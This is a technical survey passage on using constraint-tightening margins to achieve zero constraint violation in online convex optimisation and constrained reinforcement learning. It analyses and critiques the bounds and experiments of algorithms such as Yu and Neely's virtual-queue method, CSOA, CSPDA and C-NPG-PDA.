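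Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2016) obtained regret of order T^max(β, 1−β) and violation of order T^(1−β/2) for general convex constraints, for any β between 0 and 1. Adding a margin to their method would raise the regret to the larger of these two rates. The best choice is then β = 2/3, which again gives regret of order T^(2/3).

### A faster price and a constant overshoot

Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, reduced the overshoot to a constant while keeping regret of order √T. They assume Slater's condition, and they do not use a margin. Their algorithm keeps a "virtual queue" Q of past violations, an idea from the control of communication networks. With s = T^(1/4), the queue follows

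Qₜ₊₁ = max(−s g(xₜ), Qₜ + s g(xₜ)),

and the next decision is the x that minimises

∇fₜ(xₜ) · (x − xₜ) + (Qₜ₊₁ + s g(xₜ)) · s g(x) + α‖x − xₜ‖²,

where α is of order √T and keeps successive decisions close together. For a linear constraint, this minimisation is an ordinary gradient step.

Yu and Neely's algorithm differs from the earlier one by Mahdavi and colleagues mainly in how fast the weight on g(x) responds to a violation. In Yu and Neely's update, this weight is s times the queue plus a correction. One unit of excess adds s to the queue and therefore s² = √T to the weight, compared with only about 1/√T in the earlier algorithm. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the two rates differ by a factor of about 10,000. The correction counts the latest excess a second time, so the weight responds to the current excess as well as to the accumulated one. Control engineers call this a proportional term,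 and Stooke and colleagues later used it as one of their remedies for oscillation in reinforcement learning.

Slater's condition ensures that such an aggressive price does not run away. If the queue is very large, the term with g(x) dominates the minimisation. The safest decision would make that term strongly negative, so the decision that the algorithm actually picks must have slack too, and the queue shrinks. Yu and Neely show that this happens whenever the queue exceeds a level of order T^(1/4)/ζ. The net violation is at most Q/s, which is of order 1/ζ however long the run. Their explicit bound is

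Σ g(xₜ) ≤ 2M + (½(β² + 1)d² + 2M² + 2Ld) / ζ,

where d is the diameter of the decision region, L bounds the slope of the losses, β bounds the slope of the constraints and M bounds their size. (The theorem prints M² in place of 2M², but the proof arrives at 2M².) According to Yi and colleagues, the violation bound is of order T^(1/4) if Slater's condition fails.

Yu and Neely's bound implies how much regret it would add to remove the remaining constant, though they do not work this out. If V is the constant, a margin of κ = V/T cancels it. Because κ is of order 1/T, the regret it adds over T rounds is a constant of order V/ζ, and the total regret stays of order √T. V itself contains 1/ζ, so the added regret grows like 1/ζ² when the gap ζ is small.

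In the test problem, suppose that the constraint values stay within 1 even after tightening and that the margin is at most half of the gap. The bound is then V = 2 + 10/0.15, or about 69. A run of 10,000 rounds needs a margin of 0.007, compared with 1.4 for the earlier algorithm. The margin adds at most about 460 to the total loss. Yu and Neely's regret bound is 650 for 10,000 rounds and 6,500 for a million, so the margin's share of the total shrinks as the run gets longer. The run must have at least 460 rounds for the margin to stay within half of the gap.

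Adding the margin would make the method less convenient, however. Yu and Neely point out that their algorithm requires only the slope of the constraints, which the learner already has. To set κ = V/T, the designer also needs a bound on the slope of future losses and a lower bound on ζ.

The designer must also know T in advance. If T is unknown, Yu and Neely restart the algorithm for successive periods of 2, 4, 8, 16, ... rounds. The violation bound then rises from a constant to order log T, because each period adds a constant. Period i could have its own margin V/2ⁱ. In the test problem, the first eight periods (about 500 rounds in total) are too short for this, so later periods would need a slightly larger margin to compensate.

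### Margins for random data

The losses in the problems above can follow any pattern, but the constraint is fixed and the learner can evaluate it. Akhtar and colleagues study a different case. Both the objective and the constraints are averages over random data,

minimise F(x) = E[f(x, θ)] subject to Hᵢ(x) = E[hᵢ(x, θ)] ≤ 0 for every i,

and the learner sees one independent sample θₜ per step. It never observes Hᵢ itself, so it cannot tell for certain whether a decision is feasible. Their conservative stochastic optimisation algorithm (CSOA) updates the decision by

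xₜ₊₁ = Proj[xₜ − η ∇f(xₜ, θₜ) − η Σᵢ λᵢ,ₜ ∇hᵢ(xₜ, θₜ)]

and each price by

λᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = max(0, (1 − νη²) λᵢ,ₜ + η (hᵢ(xₜ, θₜ) + κ)).

Proj is projection onto a simple set such as a box. These are the updates of Mahdavi and colleagues with a margin, except that they use random samples and a separate multiplier for each constraint. But η and κ are now both of order T^(−1/2). The average of F(xₜ) exceeds the optimum by at most order T^(−1/2) in expectation, compared with order T^(−1/4) for the margin of Mahdavi and colleagues, and Σ E[Hᵢ(xₜ)] ≤ 0 for every constraint.

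The improvement comes from having a fixed objective. When F does not change, the learner can do better than the tightened optimum only by exceeding the tightened limit, and the saddle-point price λ(κ) limits how much it gains per unit of excess. With a single constraint and S now standing for the total overshoot of the tightened limit, the regret is at least −λ(κ)S, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues had to allow for −FT. Putting this into the earlier inequality gives

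S² ≤ A√T · (B√T + λ(κ)S),

so S is of order √T and a margin of order 1/√T can cancel it. Akhtar and colleagues use the same property in a slightly different way, by evaluating their summed inequality at a price one unit above λ(κ).

They also prove that violations in single steps can push the average objective below the true optimum by at most order T^(−1/2).

The faster rate again comes with large constants. For the test problem, the formula gives a margin of several hundred divided by √T, which is smaller than half of the gap only in runs of several million steps or more.

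A second version of the algorithm, FW-CSOA, also avoids the projection onto the simple set. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the point of the set that minimises a linear function and moves a short way towards it. For some sets of matrices, this takes much less computation than a projection. A single random gradient is too noisy to choose the direction, so the algorithm keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it with each new sample. The step size is of order T^(−3/4) and the margin of order T^(−1/4). Average violation is again zero in expectation, but the optimality gap shrinks only like T^(−1/4). The best projection-free methods for problems without constraints of this kind achieve T^(−1/3), and Akhtar and colleagues leave open whether a constrained method can match that rate.

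#### Fair classification

The first experiment uses the income classifier mentioned earlier, for which Akhtar and colleagues tuned the margin by trial. The Adult data set has 45,000 records of 14 features each, and the income threshold is $50,000. The constraint limits a measure of correlation between the person's sex and the classifier's score to the range −0.05 to 0.05. They chose 0.05 because it roughly satisfies the "80 per cent rule", which requires the selection rate for one group to be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the other. They trained on 28,350 records and compared CSOA with G-OCO, a method whose bound allows an average violation of order T^(−1/2). The two methods reached similar objective values and almost the same accuracy. CSOA nearly eliminated the violation and kept its ratio of selection rates fairly stable, while G-OCO's ratio varied widely.

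The tuned margin was 80/√T for a run of T steps. No classifier can satisfy both limits by more than 0.05, so the Slater gap is 0.05. In runs shorter than 2.56 million steps, about 90 passes through the training data, the margin exceeds this gap and the tightened problem has no solution.

The algorithm can still behave sensibly when the margin on a two-sided constraint is too large. Each side of the constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, and only the difference between the two multipliers pushes the classifier in one direction or the other. The margin raises both multipliers equally, so it cancels out of the difference as long as both are positive. The remaining difference pushes the correlation towards zero, which is well inside the true limits. The effect is much like requiring the correlation to be exactly zero.

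#### Matrix completion

The second experiment tests FW-CSOA on recovering a matrix from part of its entries, as a film recommendation service does with ratings. The matrix has 200 rows, 300 columns and rank 10. The algorithm receives 90 per cent of the non-zero entries and 1 per cent of the zeros, with a little noise. A missing rating often means that the viewer was not interested, so the constraint keeps the sum of squares of the missing entries small. The comparison method, SCGD, cannot handle the constraint directly, so Akhtar and colleagues used a fixed penalty instead. After 3,000 steps with 200 sampled entries each, FW-CSOA had a much smaller error than SCGD and almost no constraint violation.

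The experiment used a margin of 0.77/√T, or 0.014, although the theorem requires a margin of order T^(−1/4). The exponent makes no difference with a single run length and a tuned constant, since 0.014 is also 0.104 · T^(−1/4). It would matter if the formula were reused for a longer run. For a run 16 times as long, the experiment's formula divides the margin by 4, while the theorem's divides it by only 2. The experiment shows that a well-chosen margin can work in practice, but it cannot confirm the rate.

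### Counting every violation

All of these results concern net violation. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, came closer to the strong measure by bounding the sum of the squares of the positive excesses. Squaring gives large violations much more weight than small ones. An excess of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds has a squared total of 1 and a plain total of 100. With regret of order √T, their bound on the squared total is also of order √T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the plain total is then at most of order T^(3/4), the same rate that Mahdavi and colleagues had for net violation.

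Yi and colleagues improved this to T^(1/4) by clipping the constraint at zero, as the first section described. Their bounds also allow a trade-off, with regret of order T^max(c, 1−c) and strong violation of order T^((1−c)/2) for any c between 0 and 1. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, both regret and strong violation are of order log T. Yi and colleagues could not prove a constant bound under Slater's condition, even though their algorithm is a modification of Yu and Neely's. The clipped function max(0, g) is never negative, so no decision satisfies the clipped constraint with slack, and the argument that makes a long queue shrink no longer works. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2023) later used Slater's condition to obtain smaller strong-violation bounds, so the obstacle lies in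 this way of using the condition.

Neither Yuan and Lamperski nor Yi and colleagues use a margin. Suppose one adds a margin κ to a method of this kind. The algorithm then works with max(0, g(x) + κ), and its bound limits the sum of these terms to some V. Every round that exceeds the true limit contributes more than κ to the sum. If there are N such rounds,

strong violation ≤ V − κN, and N ≤ V/κ.

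The margin therefore limits how many rounds can exceed the true limit. Under the original bound alone, a small total violation could be spread over all T rounds. With V of order T^(1/4) and a margin of order 1/√T, the regret stays of order √T and at most about T^(3/4) rounds exceed the limit. If all constants are 1 and T = 10,000, at most 1,000 rounds exceed it.

But the argument cannot reduce the number to zero, because that would require κ > V, and V grows with T while κ can never exceed the Slater gap. For zero violation, the margin has to be larger than the worst single excess, and a bound on the total excess gives little information about when that excess occurs.

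The measured differences between algorithms are smaller than the theory suggests. Yi and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds with two-dimensional decisions and three random linear constraints, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Their clipped algorithm had only slightly less strong violation than Yu and Neely's algorithm, which has no strong guarantee. Both did much better than the method of Mahdavi and colleagues. In this simulation, a dual variable that reacts quickly seems to have mattered more than clipping.

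### Constraints that change from round to round

So far the constraint has been fixed, or fixed on average. In the hardest version of the problem, an adversary chooses a new constraint function gₜ in every round and reveals it only after the learner has picked xₜ. The learner then cannot avoid violations by using more computation.

The first obstacle is the choice of benchmark. If the learner is compared with the best fixed decision that satisfies the constraint over the whole run, Σ gₜ(x) ≤ 0, it cannot keep both its regret and its violation below linear growth. Mannor and co-authors showed this in 2009, as *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) recounts.

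A learner may have to act before it knows whether later rounds can offset a violation. For example, a learner chooses x between 0 and 1 in each of T rounds. During the first half, the reward and the constraint value are both x. During the second half, the reward is zero and the constraint value is either −x throughout or 0 throughout. In the first case, always choosing 1 earns T/2 with zero net violation, so a learner with low regret must choose values close to 1 during the first half. In the second case, the same choices leave a violation of almost T/2 that later choices cannot reduce. Keeping a margin during the first half loses reward in the first case and still leaves a large violation in the second.

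One response is to accept a lower reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes such results for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. The best known algorithms keep the violation low and compete with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward, where ρ measures the available slack. This fraction is about 23 per cent when ρ is 0.3.

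Most work in online convex optimisation instead weakens the benchmark and compares the learner only with decisions that satisfy gₜ(x) ≤ 0 in every round. The adversary must leave at least one such decision. Clipping can then be used for changing constraints too, because a benchmark that never exceeds the limit has a clipped constraint value of zero in every round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* relies on this. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) compare the bounds for this setting in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*. In the table, d is the dimension of the decision, and the row for Sinha and Vaze (2025) omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on d.

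| Work | Regret | Strong violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (2022) | √T | T^(3/4) | A convex optimisation problem |
| Sinha and Vaze (2024) | √T | √T log T | A gradient step and a projection |
| Sinha and Vaze (2025) | T^max(β, 1/2) | T^(1−β) | Order T^d |
| Vaze and Sinha (2025) | √T | At most √T log T, constant for some shapes | Gradient step and projection |
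| Balasundaram and colleagues, d = 2 only | √T | T^(1/3) | Gradient step and projection |

Sinha and Vaze's 2024 algorithm combines the loss and the violation so far into a single loss function and runs gradient descent on it. Vaze and Sinha later found a one-dimensional example in which this algorithm actually accumulates violation of order √T log T. Their 2025 algorithm instead keeps track of the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint revealed so far, takes a gradient step and projects the result onto that set. Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to avoid such projections, and the set can become more complicated with each new constraint.

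In one dimension, it is easy to see why this keeps violation low. Suppose the loss is −x, the decision lies between 0 and 1, and each constraint has the form x ≤ uₜ. A learner that always moves to the lowest limit so far exceeds a new limit only when it is lower than all earlier ones, and by no more than the size of the drop. The drops sum to at most 1, so the strong violation over the whole run is at most 1.

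In two dimensions, a new constraint can cut off a thin strip without making the set much narrower. Balasundaram and colleagues analyse the same algorithm by tracking both the perimeter and the area of the remaining set. If the learner's decision lies at a distance p from the new set and the cut has width w, the area shrinks by at least pw/2. When w is smaller than p, the perimeter shrinks by an amount proportional to p, so the sum of these distances is bounded by a constant multiple of the initial perimeter. When w is larger than p, the perimeter may shrink by only about p²/w, but the product of the perimeter and area losses is at least proportional to p³. Since the total losses of perimeter and area are both finite, Hölder's inequality limits the sum of all the distances to order T^(1/3).

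Before this result, many researchers believed that √T regret forced strong violation of order √T in two or more dimensions. The new bound disproves this for d = 2 and leaves higher dimensions open. The best lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite for any algorithm with √T regret is of order √d and does not grow with T. They conjecture that the projection algorithm achieves constant violation in two dimensions. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) studies lower bounds for this algorithm, and its references include another 2026 paper with improved guarantees, so the T^(1/3) bound may soon be improved.

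Balasundaram and colleagues describe the steps of some of the algorithms in the table, and none of these algorithms uses a margin. They also mention no margin in the work of Guo and colleagues. A fixed margin would help little in the example on the line. Suppose the learner stays κ below the lowest limit so far, and the limit then drops from 1 to 0.5. The learner exceeds the new limit by 0.5 − κ, so preventing the violation takes a margin of at least 0.5. If the limit never drops, that margin adds 0.5 to the regret in every round, so the regret grows linearly. A margin of 0.01 would prevent only violations of at most 0.01. If only net violation counts and some decision has slack in every round, a margin can still cancel the overshoot. Under the strong measure, the learner would need to know in advance how far the next constraint might move to choose a large enough margin.

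## Constrained reinforcement learning: a feasible policy at the end of training

Occupancy measures turn a CMDP into a linear programme, but the margin from convex optimisation does not carry over unchanged. The programme's balance equations contain the transition probabilities P, which the learner does not know, so it cannot move back into the feasible region after every step, as it can with the simple region in convex optimisation. While it learns, it can exceed the cost limit, and its table of visit frequencies can be one that no policy would produce.

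Bai and colleagues use a margin κ that covers both errors. Their conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm (CSPDA) applies the idea from CSOA to the linear programme over occupancy measures q, lowering the cost limit from b to b − κ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c(s, a) − b lies between −1 and 1.

### How CSPDA learns

Each balance equation gets its own dual variable v(s), so there is one for every state. The Lagrangian becomes

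L(q, λ, v) = (1 − γ) Σ ρ(s) v(s) − λκ + Σ q(s, a) A(s, a), where

A(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ (c(s, a) − b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s).

At the saddle point, v(s) is the value of starting in state s when slack adds to the reward and excess subtracts from it. A(s, a) is the gain or loss from taking action a in state s. P appears only in an average over next states, so one simulated next state gives an unbiased estimate.

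In every round, the algorithm draws a state and action with probability

μ(s, a) = (1 − δ) q(s, a) + δ/n,

where n is the number of state-action pairs and δ is below 1/2. Most queries therefore go to pairs that the current solution uses, but every pair keeps a chance of at least δ/n. The generative model returns a next state s′, and the algorithm also draws a starting state s₀ from ρ. To correct for the unequal sampling, it weights the result by w = q(s, a)/μ(s, a), which always stays below 2.

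The price of the constraint moves as in CSOA:

λ ← λ + α (w (c(s, a) − b) + κ), kept between 0 and 4/ζ.

At the same time, the state value v(s) rises by αw, v(s′) falls by αγw and v(s₀) falls by α(1 − γ). If q gives a state more weight than it receives from the start and the transitions, the rises outweigh the falls and its value grows. A higher v(s) makes weight on that state less attractive and weight on pairs that lead there more attractive, and both changes reduce the imbalance.

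Finally, the algorithm multiplies the entry q(s, a) of the sampled pair by

exp(β (Z − M)/μ(s, a)), where Z = r(s, a) − λ (c(s, a) − b) + γ v(s′) − v(s),

and rescales the table so that its entries add up to 1. The constant M is so large that Z − M is never positive. A sampled pair therefore always shrinks before the rescaling, but a good pair shrinks less. On average M lowers the exponents of all pairs equally, and the rescaling removes this common part. Its purpose is to prevent a rarely sampled pair, for which 1/μ is large, from growing enormously after one lucky draw.

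Those rare pairs would cause large errors in an ordinary gradient step. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) calculate that the standard analysis would add a factor of order √(n/δ) to the error. With 400 pairs and δ = 0.01, that factor is 200. The multiplicative update weights each pair's noise by q(s, a), so pairs that the solution hardly uses contribute little.

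After T rounds, the algorithm averages its T tables into q̄ and converts q̄ to a policy π̄. It stores no estimate of P, so Bai and colleagues call it model-free. No policy runs during training.

### Where the margin goes

The proof starts with the duality gap, which measures how far the averaged solution is from a saddle point of the tightened problem. With m constraints, its expected value is at most

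D = C √(m n log n / T) / ((1 − γ) ζ),

where C is a constant. The next task is to turn this one number into separate statements about reward, cost and balance.

Suppose q̄ exceeds the tightened limit by x. The algorithm allows prices up to 4/ζ, twice the bound on the correct price, so the worst allowed price charges 4x/ζ for the excess. The extra reward that the excess can bring is at most the correct price times x, which is 2x/ζ. The difference of 2x/ζ remains in the duality gap. The state values also have twice the range they need, so the same reasoning works for y, the sum of all balance errors. Together,

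duality gap ≥ (2/ζ) · (x + y/(1 − γ)).

Bai and colleagues use looser, separate bounds. In expectation, q̄ earns at most D less than the tightened optimum, exceeds the tightened limit by at most ζD and has balance errors of at most (1 − γ)ζD. They then set

κ = 2ζD = (2C/(1 − γ)) √(m n log n / T).

Half of this margin offsets the excess, leaving q̄ with a slack of ζD under the true limit. The gap ζ cancels out of the formula for κ, but the designer still needs it to set the cap on the Lagrange multiplier and the step sizes.

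The other half of the margin covers the error from converting q̄ into a policy. Suppose there are two rooms with no door between them. The learner starts in either with probability 1/2, and γ = 0.9. The first room has no costs. In the second, the learner's policy always takes an action with cost 1, although an action with cost 0 is available. The policy's true cost is 0.5. A table that puts 0.6 on the first room and 0.4 on the second has a balance error of only 0.01 in each room, but it implies a cost of 0.4. If the limit is 0.45, the table satisfies it with a slack of 0.05, but the policy exceeds it by 0.05.

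The error grows because a mistake in one balance equation carries over to all later steps, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example. In general, the visit frequencies of π̄ differ from q̄ by at most y/(1 − γ) in total, and Bai and colleagues' bound on y makes this difference at most ζD on average. q̄ has exactly this much slack left, so the expected cost of π̄ is at most b.

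The same calculation without a margin shows what the margin changes. All entries are averages over training runs.

| | No margin | κ = 2ζD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost to the margin | 0 | At most 2D |
| Reward lost to learning error | At most D | At most D |
| Reward lost in converting q̄ to a policy | At most ζD | At most ζD |
| Cost of q̄ | At most b + ζD | At most b − ζD |
| Cost of the returned policy | At most b + 2ζD | At most b |

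Since ζ is at most 1, the bound on the total loss of reward is 2D without a margin and 4D with one. D shrinks like 1/√T, so reaching a given accuracy with the margin takes four times as many samples. For a loss of at most ε, the algorithm still needs on the order of m n log n / ((1 − γ)² ζ² ε²) samples.

### How good the 1/ε² rate is

Bai and colleagues present this rate as a large improvement on Triple-Q, an earlier algorithm with zero violation that needs of order 1/ε⁵ samples. Ignoring constants, that is a thousand times as many samples when ε = 0.1. But Triple-Q learns without a simulator, so the two algorithms solve different problems. The paper's comparison table also lists the algorithm of Liu and colleagues as having zero violation at a rate of 1/ε², again without a simulator. That algorithm estimates P, so the claim that CSPDA is the first can hold only among model-free methods.

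The same table also misstates how CSPDA's sample complexity depends on the discount factor. It gives a rate proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while the table in the 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues gives 1/(ζ²(1 − γ)⁶). The theorem has (1 − γ)² in the denominator because it multiplies all totals by 1 − γ. Converting to ordinary discounted totals rescales both ε and ζ by that factor, which raises the exponent to 6. The first table converted only ε. At γ = 0.9, the two missing powers increase the sample complexity by a factor of 100. The corrected rate is a factor of 1/(1 − γ) above the lower bound that the later table lists for zero violation.

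### The queue and two other tests

Bai and colleagues tested CSPDA on a server with room for five waiting customers, which gives six states. At each step, the operator picks a service probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and an arrival probability of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The reward is 5 minus the number of customers waiting. One constraint keeps the discounted average of the service probability at or below 0.3. The other keeps the average of (1 − arrival probability)² at or below 0.15, so that the operator cannot shorten the queue simply by turning customers away.

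They ran 200 independent simulations of 100,000 steps with γ = 0.5. With the margin, the average constraint values stayed strictly within the limits, and the reward was similar to the reward without it. In the 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues repeated the test with 100 runs and slightly looser limits of 0.4 and 0.16. The constraint values settled slightly beyond the limits without a margin and inside them with one.

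The margin in these runs was far smaller than the proof requires. The experimenters set C = 0.02, which gives a margin of about 0.007. The terms in the proof add up to C ≈ 750 for this queue, which gives a margin above 250, and no policy could satisfy constraints tightened by that much. The run would need several hundred billion steps for the margin to fall to half of the assumed gap of 0.2. The queue's first constraint function also reaches −5, outside the range from −1 to 1 that the theorem assumes.

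So the test supports the mechanism but gives little evidence about the formula for κ. It is also an easy case for the conversion to a policy, because with γ = 0.5 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is only 2 and balance errors have little time to build up. The results are averages over 200 runs, so individual runs may still have returned policies over the limit.

The 2023 paper adds a random CMDP with 100 states and 4 actions, so 10,000 samples give 25 per state-action pair. Over 100 runs, the margin substantially improved the constraint value and reduced the reward only slightly.

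Its other new test is flawed because the theorem does not apply to it. In a 15 × 15 grid, the learner must pass through a wall with two openings. The shorter route leads through a restricted cell with a constraint value of −1. All other cells have a value of 0, and the total must not be negative. No policy can achieve a positive total, so the Slater gap is zero, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The margin still helped, probably because it raises the Lagrange multiplier in every round, even when the learner avoids the restricted cell. In a long enough run, the multiplier then stays at its cap and acts as a fixed, high penalty.

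### From an average to a single training run

The joint inequality, unlike the separate bounds in the proof, gives a useful bound on the probability that a single training run returns a policy over the true limit. It implies that the average excess over the tightened limit, including the conversion error, is at most ζD/2, a quarter of the margin. A policy exceeds the true limit only if this excess is larger than the whole margin. Since the excess is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that this happens in at most one training run in four.

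Reducing this to one in a hundred by the same argument takes a margin 25 times as large. The bound on the lost reward then rises from 4D to 52D, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 170 times as many samples. Testing the returned policy in the simulator, and training again if it fails, takes far fewer samples. Estimating the policy's cost to within κ takes on the order of 1/κ² simulated runs, which is much smaller than the number of samples used for training.

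Bai and colleagues motivate zero violation with power systems and autonomous vehicles, where a violation could be catastrophic, but the margin does not cover differences between the simulator and the real system. Suppose the simulator puts half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states for every state and action. At γ = 0.9, a table that is valid in the simulator then has a total balance error of up to 0.009 in the real system. By the conversion argument, the policy's visit frequencies can differ from those in the simulator by ten times that, and its cost can be up to 0.09 higher. A designer would have to add this to κ, and more samples from the same simulator would not reduce it.

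CSPDA also cannot run unchanged on the real system, because it jumps to a new state and action in every round and draws a fraction δ of its queries uniformly from all state-action pairs, including dangerous ones.

### Policies with parameters

A table with one entry per state and action is impractical for large problems. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy*, Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy π_θ, such as a neural network. They call their method the conservative natural policy gradient primal-dual algorithm (C-NPG-PDA).

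An ordinary gradient step can change the action probabilities a great deal along one direction of θ and hardly at all along another. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change of θ affects the probabilities. Inverting this matrix is difficult, so the algorithm finds the same direction by regression. It looks for the vector u that minimises the average of

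((1 − γ) u · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) − A(s, a))²

over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Here A(s, a) is again the advantage of an action, now relative to the current policy. After N samples, the algorithm updates

θ ← θ + η₁ u and

λ ← λ + η₂ (estimated C(π_θ) − b + κ), kept between 0 and 2/((1 − γ) ζ).

The estimates come from simulated runs that stop after each step with probability 1 − γ. A run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so on average the plain sum of its rewards or costs equals the discounted total. To estimate an advantage, the algorithm needs one run that starts with action a in state s and another that starts in s and follows the policy, so it must be able to return to a chosen state. Bai and colleagues state in their comparison table that the method needs no generative model, but their estimation routine has one among its inputs.

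For an accuracy of ε, the method needs of order 1/ε² iterations with of order 1/ε² samples each, or 1/ε⁴ samples in total. The best earlier results in the paper's comparison for general policy classes needed 1/ε⁶. The improvement comes from a tighter analysis of the gradient steps and would hold without a margin too. The total also grows like 1/ζ⁴ as the Slater gap ζ shrinks, because the cap on λ contains 1/ζ, so halving the gap multiplies the number of samples by 16.

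#### Errors that more samples do not remove

Two approximation errors enter the bounds. The first, ε₁, is the squared error of the regression under the visits of the optimal policy, even though the algorithm fits it to the visits of the current one. The second, ε₂, is the largest error in any action probability when π_θ imitates an arbitrary policy. It appears because the mixture behind the price of a margin must have a close match among the available policies. The average loss of reward is of order

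√ε₁/(1 − γ) + ε₂/(1 − γ)² + ε.

At γ = 0.9, an ε₂ of 0.01 can contribute a loss of order 1, when the highest possible total reward is 10.

The first error also enters the margin:

κ = ζ√ε₁ + terms that shrink as the numbers of iterations and samples grow.

The margin must stay above ζ√ε₁ however long training lasts. Once √ε₁ reaches 1, this term alone is as large as the Slater gap. At γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, λ is capped at 20, and the advantage, which includes the cost multiplied by λ, can be as large as 410. A typical regression error of 1, about 0.25% of that maximum, is enough to make the tightened problem infeasible. The designer cannot measure ε₁ in advance because it depends on the optimal policy.

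The proof also requires every direction in parameter space to change the policy by at least some minimum amount. A Gaussian policy with a linear mean satisfies this, but many neural networks do not. In a network with rectified linear units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. The paper's abstract refers to continuous state and action spaces, but one of the bounds contains the logarithm of the number of actions, which is infinite for a continuous action set.

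#### An average over all iterations

C-NPG-PDA has a weaker constraint guarantee than CSPDA because it bounds only the average cost of all the policies produced during training, which makes it a net guarantee. CSPDA averages its tables and returns one policy. Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't work the same way, because the average network can behave quite differently from the networks being averaged. A user could deploy the policy from a randomly chosen iteration, which meets the limit on average. The last network, which most practitioners would deploy, has no guarantee of its own.

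Bai and colleagues tested the method on a random CMDP with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.8. The policy had 35 features for 50 state-action pairs, so it could not represent every policy exactly. They compared a margin of 0.5 with no margin over 7,000 iterations. The violation disappeared only with the margin. The reward rose similarly in both cases, though slightly faster with the margin.

The size of this margin makes the result hard to interpret. The constraint values were drawn uniformly between −0.71 and 0.29, so a policy that always picks the safest of five such actions has an average value of about 0.12 per step, or roughly 0.6 in total. In a typical problem of this kind, a margin of 0.5 would take up most of the Slater gap, and one would expect a visible loss of reward. There was no such loss, but one small random problem is not enough to determine why, and it does not show how the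 method behaves in large or continuous spaces.

### Concave objectives

Bai and colleagues extend CSPDA to a concave objective f(q) and constraints h(q) ≥ κ with concave h, where q is the occupancy measure. The ordinary CMDP is a special case. The extension also covers goals that are not sums of rewards, such as exploring the environment evenly by maximising the entropy of state visits, which is concave in q.

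The main change is that the extended algorithm samples only the transitions and computes the gradients of f and h exactly from its current table, so the designer must know both functions in advance. CSPDA instead estimates rewards, costs and transitions from the same sampled pair. This works because all three enter the Lagrangian linearly, but the same kind of estimate would be biased for a nonlinear function.

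The margin gains two factors:

κ = (2 L_f L_h C/(1 − γ)) √(m n log n / T),

where L_f and L_h limit how fast f and h can change with q, and the paper sets both to at least 1. The faster h changes, the more a given balance error can shift the constraint value. The rate is still 1/ε², but the number of samples also grows with L_f² L_h².

This factor can be large for entropy. Entropy has an infinite slope where a visit frequency is zero, so Bai and colleagues add a small constant to every frequency. With 100 states, a constant of 0.001 and the objective scaled to a maximum of 1, L_f is at least about 12, which raises the bound on the number of samples by a factor of at least 140. A larger constant reduces this factor but moves the objective further from true entropy.

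In 2023, Bai and colleagues described the combination of parameterised policies, concave objectives and constraints as an open problem. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* had already used a margin with a policy-based method and a concave objective, so the open problem seems narrower than they described.

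## How many extra samples strict feasibility needs

The sample complexity of CSPDA contains a factor of 1/ζ², so it grows quickly as the Slater gap ζ shrinks. This factor could come from the algorithm or from the problem itself. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) answers this question for learners with a simulator by comparing relaxed and strict feasibility. Both require a policy whose reward is at most ε below the optimum, but only relaxed feasibility lets the policy's expected cost exceed the limit, by up to ε.

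| Target | Expected cost | Limit used for planning | Samples, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | At most b + ε | b + 3ε/8 | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Strict | At most b | b − ε(1 − γ)ζ/20 | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Rewards and costs are discounted totals between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 they and ζ can reach 10. Both guarantees hold with high probability for a single training run, whereas CSPDA's holds only on average over runs. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the same two definitions.

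The relaxed rate is the best possible rate for a decision process with no constraint. A learner that may exceed the limit by ε therefore needs no more samples, up to logarithmic factors, than a learner with no constraint.

### Estimate the model, tighten the limit, solve

The algorithm first draws N next states for every state-action pair and uses their frequencies as an estimate of P. It then plans in this estimated model without drawing further samples. Writing Ĉ(π) for a policy's cost in the model and b′ for the planning limit, it repeats two steps:

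πₜ = the best policy for the reward r − λₜ c,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η (Ĉ(πₜ) − b′), kept within a fixed range and rounded to a grid.

The first step is an unconstrained planning problem, which any standard solver can handle. The algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies πₜ, and the guarantee applies only to their average.

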